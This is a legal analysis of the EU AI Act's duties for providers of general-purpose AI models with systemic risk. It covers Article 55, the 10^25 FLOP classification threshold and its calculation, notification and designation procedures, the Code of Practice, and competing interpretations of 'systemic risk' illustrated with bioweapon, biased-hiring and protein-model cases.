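# Assessing and mitigating systemic risk under the EU AI Act: what the duty on general-purpose AI models means

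## What does the AI Act require of the makers of the most advanced models?

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages up to 2028. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring people who want a loan. One short chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into many products. In that chapter, Article 55 puts extra duties on the companies that make the most advanced of these models. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the "systemic risks" that the models may create at Union level, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

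The article does not specify which tests a company should run, how much risk it may leave in place or when it has done enough.

### A product-safety law

The Act is product-safety law. The EU has no general power to regulate technology, but its treaties let it replace differing national rules with common ones so that goods and services can move freely within the internal market. The legislators relied mainly on that power, so the Act uses the vocabulary of markets. A company is a "provider" if it develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, whether through a download, a paid interface for programmers or a chatbot on a website. This applies even if the provider is based in California or charges nothing.

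The Act sorts uses of AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. The levels run from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses in hiring or critical infrastructure, to uses with little or no risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, and that the Act treats these models according to their capabilities.

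That makes the difference between a model and a system important. A model is the trained component, in practice a very large file of numbers (the parameters) and the code to run it. A system is what a person uses, and it combines the model with an interface, filters and perhaps a search tool. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that could end up in civilian or military machines. Article 55 applies to the maker of the model, who often has no control over the systems that use it.

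*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Act, confines its safety chapter to models. But it says a provider should also consider the software that others may foreseeably build the model into and the computing power available when it runs, because both affect what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

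Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these basic duties, but they lose the exemption once a model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model, for short). Article 55 applies only to systemic-risk models.

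### What each kind of text is worth in law

Much of the argument about Article 55 turns on texts other than Article 55, and they do not all carry the same weight.

The articles and annexes of the Act bind companies directly in every member state, without the need for national legislation. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, give the legislators' reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own. For example, the expectation that providers assess and mitigate risk continuously throughout a model's life appears in recital 114, and the Commission reads it into Article 55(1).

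The Commission can also adopt binding acts where an article gives it the power. Delegated acts may amend or supplement minor parts of the law, and implementing acts set out how to apply it uniformly.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from here on the Guidelines, have less legal force than the Act. The Commission states that they do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider is therefore free to disagree with the Guidelines if it is willing to defend its position before the Court.

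Providers may choose whether to sign the Code of Practice (the Code). Article 56 provides for such codes, and the Commission may give one "general validity" across the Union through an implementing act. Unless the Commission does so, a company that has not signed has no obligations under the Code itself.

### The four duties in Article 55

In its questions and answers on the Guidelines, the European Commission breaks Article 55(1) into four duties, which correspond to points (a) to (d).

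Under point (a), a provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave or give dangerous help. No official European standard for these evaluations exists yet, and the Commission concedes in the Guidelines that the field of outside evaluators is still developing and that their methods may at first be inconsistent. The state of the art changes from month to month, and the Act does not name anyone to decide what it is at a given moment. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) fills some of the gap. Its signatories accept that they will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out.

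Point (b), the broadest, requires a provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as, roughly, a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the Union market, that can spread at scale through the firms and users who depend on the model. The Act does not define "assess" or "mitigate". Assessing a risk could mean a week of reading or a year of laboratory work, and mitigating it could mean making it only slightly smaller.

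The legislators knew how to write an end point when they wanted one. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk AI system must bring the remaining risk down to a level judged acceptable. Article 55 has no such sentence. The word "acceptable" enters through the Code, whose signatories commit to processes meant to keep the systemic risks from their models acceptable. On the bare text of the Act, then, a company could claim to have mitigated a grave risk that is still grave. I doubt that the argument would get far with the Commission →

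 whose position in the Guidelines is that measures should be effective, adequate and proportionate to the risks. That excludes token efforts, though it still gives no level to aim for.

Point (c) requires the provider to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. It must report them to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these companies) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must do so without undue delay, but Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The Act defines a serious incident for AI systems, so the Commission had to adapt the definition to models in the Guidelines, which also include serious cybersecurity breaches.

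Under point (d), the provider must give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity, because anyone who copies the file containing the model's parameters can run the model without the maker's filters or monitoring. Protection that is adequate against a lone criminal may do little to stop a foreign intelligence service, and the two levels of protection cost very different amounts. The article does not specify which attacker a company has to plan for.

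There is a decent case for leaving the wording this open. A list of required tests from 2024 would look dated by now, whereas an open duty can adapt as the technology changes. The drawback is that a provider cannot be sure it has complied, and a regulator that wants to punish a breach must first establish what the duty required.

### How a model enters the class

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission can also place a model in this class by deciding that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

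Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the total computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

A provider can estimate the figure with a short formula. For large language models of a common design, the European Commission accepts the approximation

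C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training run. The 6 reflects how training works. To process one token, the model uses each parameter for about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more.

Take the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

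6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to the German magazine article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The Commission allows an error of 30% in such estimates, and the model would still be well above the threshold if the figure were that much lower.

A provider may instead estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually reach. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and reaches 50% of it. On those assumptions, ten thousand H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

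The total generally covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, even data the provider discards. The provider does not have to count safety testing, failed experiments, or the compute that trained the "parent" model in distillation, a technique for passing a large model's abilities to a smaller one. A distilled model can therefore be much more capable than one would expect from its counted compute.

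The Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk in such cases. Under Annex XIII, it must consider the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used for training, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's reach among businesses and the number of registered end-users. The Act also presumes that a model has significant reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

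On the wording of Article 51, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP falls into the class automatically if it is as capable as the most advanced models. But the duty to notify the Commission currently depends on compute (or on a large modification of a model already in the class), so the Commission would have to learn of such a model in some other way. A delegated act with capability benchmarks could help, but it does not seem close. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of an internal Commission note, lists systemic-risk criteria among the "de-prioritised" items.

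### Is 10^25 still the right number?

Critics mostly complain that the 10^25 threshold now covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs who drafted the Code, supported a revision. The threshold stays at 10^25 unless the Commission changes it, which it can do alone by delegated act. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, but in April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that it had still not committed to an update, although he expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

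The choice of number depends on what the class is for, which is disputed. The Commission expects the bar for "high-impact capabilities" to rise as the best models improve, so a model that was among the leaders in 2024 may no longer qualify two years later. This makes sense if the aim is to supervise whoever is at the frontier, where new and poorly understood risks appear first. It makes less sense if the aim is to guard against harm, because a model that could help someone attack a power grid would be just as useful to the attacker after a rival released a better one.

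### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Notification is therefore often due well before the model reaches the threshold. Companies plan and reserve computing power before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins and to notify then if the estimate is above 10^25. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep monitoring the compute it actually uses. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the amount.

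The provider may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, despite the compute used to train it. The provider bears the burden of proving this. It should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, and is strongly advised to add technical details such as the architecture and the training data. The Commission then assesses whether this evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, and also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

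A provider could also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission rules out probably the most tempting version of this argument, that the company's safeguards have removed the danger. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how the provider fulfils Article 55. This seems right, because otherwise a company could use its safety measures to escape the rules under which those measures are checked.

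The duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition. They continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, and end only when it tells the provider that it accepts those arguments. Before the Commission rejects them, the provider has a right to be heard and to see its file. If the facts later change substantially, the provider has to notify the Commission again. If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and it then needs new reasons.

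### When someone else modifies the model

Many firms take an existing model and train it further. The Act does not specify when such a firm becomes a provider itself, but the European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

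For the Llama model above, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which by the same formula equals training on about 5.2 trillion additional tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach that threshold. If a firm cannot learn or estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

A firm whose changes to a systemic-risk model cross the threshold must notify the Commission and meet all the Article 55 duties for the modified model, because the Commission considers that the original maker could not reasonably have foreseen the change in risk.

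The weakness of the one-third test is that a modification can change a model's risk while using little compute. Training an openly available model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes only a small fraction of the original compute. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant. But that would go against its own rule of thumb and its public assurance that most fine-tuning does not bring a firm under these duties.

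### Three ways to show compliance

Under Article 55(2), a provider can use a code of practice, a harmonised standard or other adequate means to show that it meets the duties.

The Code of Practice is the main means developers use to show that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission has accepted it as adequate for that purpose. Most of the large American developers have signed it, though Meta, the best-known exception, has not. The Commission says it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

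A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and whose reference is then published in the EU's Official Journal. Unlike the Code, it creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal duty, as far as the standard covers it, and anyone who says otherwise has to rebut that presumption.

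Only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament briefing, and the Commission draws the same contrast with the Code in its Guidelines. In Objective A of the Code, Samwald and colleagues write that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Code is sometimes said to bring the same presumption, an understandable mistake because the Commission itself presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. A signatory that follows every measure in the Code has a strong argument that it has complied, but the Commission or the Court could still find that it breached Article 55.

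As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested a standard for general-purpose models. It requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed two deadlines, and the first harmonised standard came out in October 2026. At that pace, providers of general-purpose models will rely on the Code or their own methods for years.

The Code is voluntary, but a company that chooses its own methods must explain to the AI Office how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's practices with the measures in the Code, and warns that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models. A provider that refuses to sign the Code will therefore probably still be measured against it.

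### The dates

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

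In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and headlines about a delayed AI Act refer to this change. The dates for general-purpose models stayed the same. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) still lists August 2025 as the start of the duties and August 2026 as the start of the power to fine.

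There is no confirmed revision of the Guidelines either. The Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm note, gives the Guidelines two dates in 2026, one in April and one in July. This might suggest a new version, but the criteria the note describes are already in the 2025 text.

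## What does "systemic risk" mean in the Act's own words?

The definition of "systemic risk" helps determine whether a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk. It also limits what the provider of such a model must assess and mitigate, because Article 55(1)(b) covers only systemic risks. A company that reads the term narrowly will test for fewer dangers than one that reads it broadly, and the text offers support for both readings.

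Article 3(65) packs everything into one sentence. In the official wording, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the sentence has four parts:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market".
- That impact must come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on society as a whole or on interests such as health, security and fundamental rights.
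- It must be a risk that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning the firms and users between the model's maker and the people its products affect.

Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act gives no formula for combining them, so a remote chance of disaster and a near-certainty of moderate harm can both be serious risks. Because a risk must involve possible harm, a model doesn't create a systemic risk merely by being popular, despite the reference to reach in the definition of systemic risk. Reach can only make a harm larger or more likely. Foreseeable effects are enough, so a provider cannot wait for harm to occur before it starts its assessment.

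Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" only by comparison: a model has them if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. The definition doesn't mention harm or any particular skill, so a model could presumably qualify by equalling the leading models at mathematics and programming, regardless of what it knows about viruses. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls the definition recursive because the only way to learn what counts as high-impact is to look at what the best models already do. Carey also objects that nobody can really establish a model's capabilities until developers have worked with it, so any earlier assessment is an approximation.

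Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk, which Article 3(65) does not. The European Commission's *General FAQ* of late 2024 lists several: lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, unintended problems in controlling autonomous models, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale. A recital cannot add to the definition, but a reading that excluded all of these examples would be hard to defend.

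Lawyers who disagree about such wording use standard methods of interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on a different part of the Code, lists them as literal interpretation (the ordinary meaning of the words), systematic interpretation (the surrounding text and related law) and teleological interpretation (the purpose of the rule). It adds the principle of *effet utile*, under which a court prefers a reading that gives a provision some practical effect. For Article 3(65), these methods sometimes support different readings.

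### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

Most of the argument concerns the word "specific". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sets out three readings, in which the word applies to the category of risk, the level of risk, or the capability behind the risk.

On the category reading, a type of danger counts only if less capable models do not create it at all. Hacker and colleagues list support for cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and bioterrorism as examples of such types. Older models already contribute to all of these to some degree, so the category reading would leave the definition covering very little and exclude most of Recital 110's examples. A lawyer could avoid this by defining the categories more narrowly, for example as "help that takes a novice through the whole process", which older models may well be unable to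 give. But the comparison would then be about how much help a model gives, which is the same test as the level reading.

Under the level reading, a danger is specific to the most advanced models if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher in them than in less advanced models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a biological attack would kill 10,000 people, and that the yearly chance of one is 1 in 100,000 with an older model and 1 in 10,000 with a frontier model. The expected toll rises from 0.1 deaths a year to 1, a tenfold increase that would surely be significant.

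Suppose an old model and a new one each screen a million job applications, and each wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 20,000, because of the applicant's ethnicity. On the level reading, the new model creates no systemic risk, because it does no more harm than the old one. Hacker and colleagues accept that a risk does not count as systemic if it is roughly the same in both kinds of model, however high it is in absolute terms.

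The presence reading is the widest because it requires only that the most advanced models have the capability, even if many other models have it too. Writing text and generating images would qualify. The definition would then cover discrimination at scale and hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer wider wording, but conclude that the level reading prevails. That reading fits Article 3(2), which treats risk as a matter of degree, and Recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. If a risk increases with capability, weaker models must already pose some of it.

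Their reasons for rejecting the presence reading vary in strength. Two are that the Code describes the relevant capabilities narrowly, such as offensive cyber skills, and that under the Guidelines only the most advanced models seem to have high-impact capabilities. But both texts came after the Act and cannot change it. The better reason is that Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, and there would be little point in measuring either if the ability to write a paragraph were enough.

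Scholars put a lot of weight on a fairly narrow passage of the Guidelines. In paragraph 34, the European Commission accepts that a provider can show its model poses no systemic risk by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. Paragraph 35 lists the evidence, mainly benchmark results. This fits poorly with the presence reading, under which a mediocre benchmark score would prove nothing about the risk. But it doesn't settle whether the category reading or the level reading is right. In its introduction to the Guidelines, the Commission describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models", which taken literally is closer to the category reading.

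The level reading is also hard for a provider to apply, because the Act does not specify which older model to use for comparison or how large the difference must be. A company that compares each release only with its predecessor might find a 30% increase in risk every time and never call it significant. After five releases, the risk would be 3.7 times as high. Comparing with a fixed older model would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the model.

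The Act's definition is awkward to apply to hallucinations, because newer models generally make fewer false statements. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now old models. On error rates alone, the most advanced models are safer. A provider could still have to treat hallucination as a systemic risk if its model's errors are more convincing and people therefore act on them more often. Showing this would require evidence about users that benchmarks don't provide, and Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow route to including hallucinations.

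They are more confident about environmental harm, which they would include because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. The definition does not easily support this, because it ties the risk to what the model can do, while electricity consumption depends on how large the model is and how long it runs.

### "A significant impact on the Union market"

The market requirement reflects the Act's legal basis in the internal market. It seems strange at first because few people would describe a pandemic or a rigged election mainly as a market event.

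Under an economic reading, which takes the words literally, the risk must affect trade, production, employment or another commercial interest on a significant scale. Harm to dignity, privacy or democratic debate would count only if it also had such effects. Hacker and colleagues consider this reading possible but outdated.

They prefer to treat fundamental rights as part of the market itself. The EU's internal market exists through law, and that law includes equal treatment, consumer protection and the rights in the EU Charter. On this view, a model that undermines those rights on a large scale affects the Union market even if economists cannot quantify the loss.

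The text partly supports this view. Article 3(65) refers to a market impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, so the legislators evidently thought that such effects could lead to a market impact. Article 1 includes the protection of fundamental rights among the Act's aims. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis but does not require a market impact for its systemic risks, so the treaties did not require the legislators to adopt an economic test.

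But the wording also supports the opposite reading, because the words "significant impact on the Union market" would add nothing if every serious violation of rights were automatically a market impact. Hacker and colleagues concede that the text is inconclusive and that a provider or regulator still has to show a separate market impact. They suggest that new guidelines or a new recital should clarify the point and that the legislators should eventually delete the market-impact requirement.

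In practice, this choice probably matters less than the one about "specific", because almost any harm large enough to worry a regulator will have an economic side. An epidemic closes businesses, and a disabled power grid stops factories. The readings lead to different results where the damage is mainly moral or political, such as a flood of fake sexual images of private individuals, or manipulation that leaves an election result in doubt without disrupting business. Even then, the economic reading may only add paperwork, because the Commission would have to document economic damage that is not its real concern.

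The Commission's public statements do not suggest that it will insist on an economic test. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission included threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. A press statement is weak legal authority, and this one doesn't explain how the market requirement is met. It does make the Commission unlikely to argue for the narrow reading in court, although a company defending itself against a fine might.

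### "Propagated at scale across the value chain"

This part of the definition concerns how a harm spreads. Hacker and colleagues describe the spread as vertical, from a model down into the services and applications that other firms build with it. If a leading language model has a consistent bias, the same bias can appear in recruitment software, credit decisions and content moderation at the same time, even if the firms involved have never dealt with one another. Because each firm sees only its own product, they may all miss it.

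The requirement excludes harm that doesn't spread beyond its source. If a bank configures its customer chatbot badly and the chatbot gives wrong advice on mortgages, the bank caused the error. The error could affect thousands of customers without being a systemic risk from the underlying model. If the wrong advice comes from the model, and every bank that uses the model passes it on, it could be a systemic risk.

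The definition covers risks that "can be" propagated, even if they have not spread yet, so the provider has to consider possible spread as well as present customers. This matters for a new model, which has no value chain before its release.

The phrase fits less comfortably with a single terrorist who gets help from a chatbot to spread a disease, because the disease can pass from person to person without involving any software firm. The phrase is probably best applied to the dangerous capability. Every product built on the model inherits some of its knowledge of biology, so an attacker who is refused by one product can try the others. Recital 110 supports this reading, since its own examples include lower barriers to biological weapons. If the harm itself had to pass from firm to firm, the Act would exclude one of the dangers that the legislators most clearly had in mind.

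### Is it enough to be among the most advanced?

Under Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model "shall be classified" as a systemic-risk model if it meets "any" of the listed conditions, one of which is having high-impact capabilities. Read literally, the provision covers any general-purpose model with such capabilities, even if nobody has first identified a systemic risk. The European Commission starts from the same reading in the Guidelines.

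Hacker and colleagues think high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient. In their view, the model must also pose a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65), which requires the risk to have a significant impact and be able to spread. Otherwise, the law would label a model as systemically risky even if it wasn't.

Their example is a model with near-perfect guardrails, but the Commission has already rejected arguments based on safeguards. The case against the literal reading doesn't depend on that example. Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that its model, "due to its specific characteristics", poses no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement". This wording implies that a model can meet the capability condition without posing systemic risks. The Commission agrees that such cases may exist. Its *General FAQ* on the Guidelines, which is later than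 the 2024 document of the same name, lets a provider argue either that its model lacks top-level capabilities or that it poses no systemic risks "for other reasons".

Both sides accept that a highly capable model might escape the duties, but they disagree about what happens before it does. Hacker and colleagues hold that a model without systemic risk does not meet the test for classification, whereas the Commission holds that the model is in the class until the Commission removes it, and that the provider has to comply in the meantime. Suppose a company skips its evaluations because it is convinced that its model is harmless, and persuades the Commission a year later. The company was in breach for that year on the Commission's approach, but arguably did nothing wrong on the alternative.

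The Commission's approach is easier to apply. A regulator can compare benchmark scores fairly quickly, whereas finding out whether a model poses a systemic risk is the task that Article 55 gives to the provider. If the duty began only once somebody had established the risk, a company could avoid it by not assessing its model.

The Guidelines give no example of a successful argument "for other reasons", so it is harder to say what one would look like. A provider might argue that it has licensed its model to a single research institute, so the model's risks can't spread through a value chain. The Commission could reply that restricting access is itself a safeguard and therefore no ground for exemption, a point the Guidelines don't address.

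There is a mismatch in the opposite direction too. The Commission can designate a model that has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In its 2024 questions and answers, it wrote that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and carry out longer tasks. This makes sense as policy, but it fits badly with a definition that limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Read strictly, that definition could leave the provider of a hugely popular model with modest capabilities with a duty to assess systemic risks but none to assess. A court would probably avoid that result by relying on *effet utile*, the principle that a law should be read so that it has practical effect, and reading the definition more loosely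 for designated models.

Hacker and colleagues would solve both problems by separating two questions that the Act combines. The law would define systemic risk by the harm alone. It would then limit the Article 55 duties to certain models for openly practical reasons, such as sparing small firms or concentrating the regulator's resources, using a threshold based on compute, benchmarks, release date or the size of the provider. Leaving a model below the threshold outside the regime would not imply that it was safe. This design is cleaner, but it would require amending the Act.

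### When the frontier moves

Because the definition compares models with one another, a model's legal position can change while the model stays the same. Hacker and colleagues call this the moving-target problem. Suppose a model leads the field in its first year, and hospitals, recruiters and software firms build it into their products. Two years later, its rivals are far better. On the wording of Article 3(64), the older model has lost its high-impact capabilities because it no longer matches the most advanced models, even though its users, its weaknesses and the harm it could do may not have changed.

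The European Commission accepts the premise, since it expects the bar to rise as the best models improve. The 2024 questions and answers also mention that the class may change because society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. This is partly right, since banks learn to check for a type of AI-assisted fraud once it is familiar. But adaptation is slower and less certain where the defence is a vaccine or a rebuilt power station, and a rival developer's progress does not speed it up.

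The presumption in Article 51(2) still applies to a model as it ages, because the compute used to train it never shrinks, unless the Commission raises the threshold. The Guidelines also tie the assessment of a provider's counter-arguments to the time of notification. They describe how to seek reassessment of a model that the Commission has designated individually, but give no equivalent for an aging model covered by the presumption. A cautious provider would keep complying. If the Commission raises the threshold, the presumption could stop applying to a group of older models on the same day, including some still in wide use.

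The problem reappears in the level reading of "specific", where it is less visible and perhaps more serious. That reading compares the most advanced models with lesser ones, which are also improving. If a frontier model is the only one able to guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, the risk is clearly specific to it. If dozens of ordinary models can do the same three years later, the danger to the public is greater, because many more people have access to such help. Yet the gap between the best models and the rest has narrowed, and a provider at the frontier could argue that the risk is no longer specific to its model. A sensible regulator would reject this argument, either by comparing the model with a fixed older one or by looking at what people could do without AI, but neither comparison appears in Article 3(65).

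The reverse difficulty arises when progress stalls. If thirty models perform about equally well, all of them may match the most advanced, and the class grows without any new capability. Hacker and colleagues note that "most advanced" then becomes hard to apply at all.

Carey concludes more generally that rules meant to be future-proof are always based on past models, because each revision of the thresholds relies on observing models that already exist. In Carey's view, the legislators put off deciding which risks they wanted to prevent. That goes a little too far, since Recital 110 gives a reasonable idea of the dangers. But it's a fair description of Article 3(64), since a company that read only that article would learn nothing about what to look for.

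### Three cases

The readings lead to the same answer for some dangers and different answers for others. The table applies them to a leading chatbot helping with a biological weapon, a widely used model giving biased hiring advice, and ESM3, a model that designs proteins. The ESM3 entries assume that it counts as a general-purpose model, which is doubtful.

| Part of the definition | Biological weapon | Biased hiring advice | ESM3 |
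|---|---|---|---|
| "Specific", by category | Probably not, since older models give some help | No, since older models are biased too | Probably not, since other protein models exist |
| "Specific", by level | Yes, if the model gives markedly more help | Disputed | Possibly, but nobody has measured it |
| "Specific", by presence | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Market, economic reading | Yes | Yes, with evidence of economic harm | Yes |
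| Market, including rights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spread through the value chain | Yes, if the capability is what spreads | Yes | Probably, since anyone can copy the open version |

The biological weapon is the easy case. Only the category reading excludes it outright, and Recital 110's mention of biological risks is a good reason to distrust that reading. On the level reading, whether the risk is systemic depends on how much more a person can do with the new model than with an older one. If the difference is very small, the risk is not systemic, even though the subject is frightening.

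Biased hiring advice is a much harder case because the evidence on whether more advanced models are more biased is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which training on feedback reduced certain explicit biases in larger models. They also cite a study in which implicit bias, which shows up in associations rather than open statements, seemed to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. A large comparison across models found that bias depends on the model and the context, and that larger size does not guarantee fairness.

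They nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, mainly because, they argue, people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. Article 3(2) allows this argument, because a harm that affects more people is more severe. Its weak point is the link to capability. A cheap, older model can also have an enormous number of users, and employers may prefer it for sorting applications because of its price. Where that happens, the level reading excludes the risk. Recital 110 supports their conclusion by mentioning discrimination at scale, but a recital can't make up for the lack of evidence that the models differ in this way.

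The market requirement is easier to meet. Hacker and colleagues point out that biased hiring prevents employers from matching people with the right jobs, which is an economic loss as well as an injustice. So even the economic reading can include this case, if somebody gathers the evidence.

Job applicants would still have some protection if the bias were not a systemic risk. Recruitment software is among the Act's high-risk uses, so its provider will have separate duties once the postponed rules apply. But each recruitment firm would then have to find the bias in its own product, usually with less access to the model, whereas classifying it as a systemic risk would require the model's maker to look for it once, in the model itself.

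The dispute about Article 51 can matter here too. A leading chatbot that poses a biological risk is in the class under any reading. If an equally capable model's only large-scale danger were biased advice, the Commission would still place it in the class, but under Hacker and colleagues' approach its status would depend on whether the bias counts as a systemic risk.

ESM3 seems to fail at an earlier stage. The model works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. A user supplies part of this information and the model fills in the rest, so a researcher can design new proteins on a computer before making any in a laboratory. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's abilities with the seven steps from the intention to commit a biological attack to the release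 of the agent. It concludes that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation. The smallest version is free to download, while the larger ones are available through an interface with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are based on the model's documentation, and they have not tested them by experiment. Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Still, the possible harm is of the type that Recital 110 describes.

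Article 3(63) is an obstacle to classifying ESM3 as a systemic-risk model. Only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model, and a general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures and annotate functions, but only for proteins. The Act doesn't specify whether generality within one field is enough. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 99 weighs against including it, because its examples are text, audio, images and video.

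The European Commission's Guidelines count against treating ESM3 as a general-purpose model, because it neither reads nor writes human language. Under their indicative test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission explains that models with language can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that nothing else gives such a wide range of capabilities. Its examples of excluded models include those trained only to model weather patterns or physical systems.

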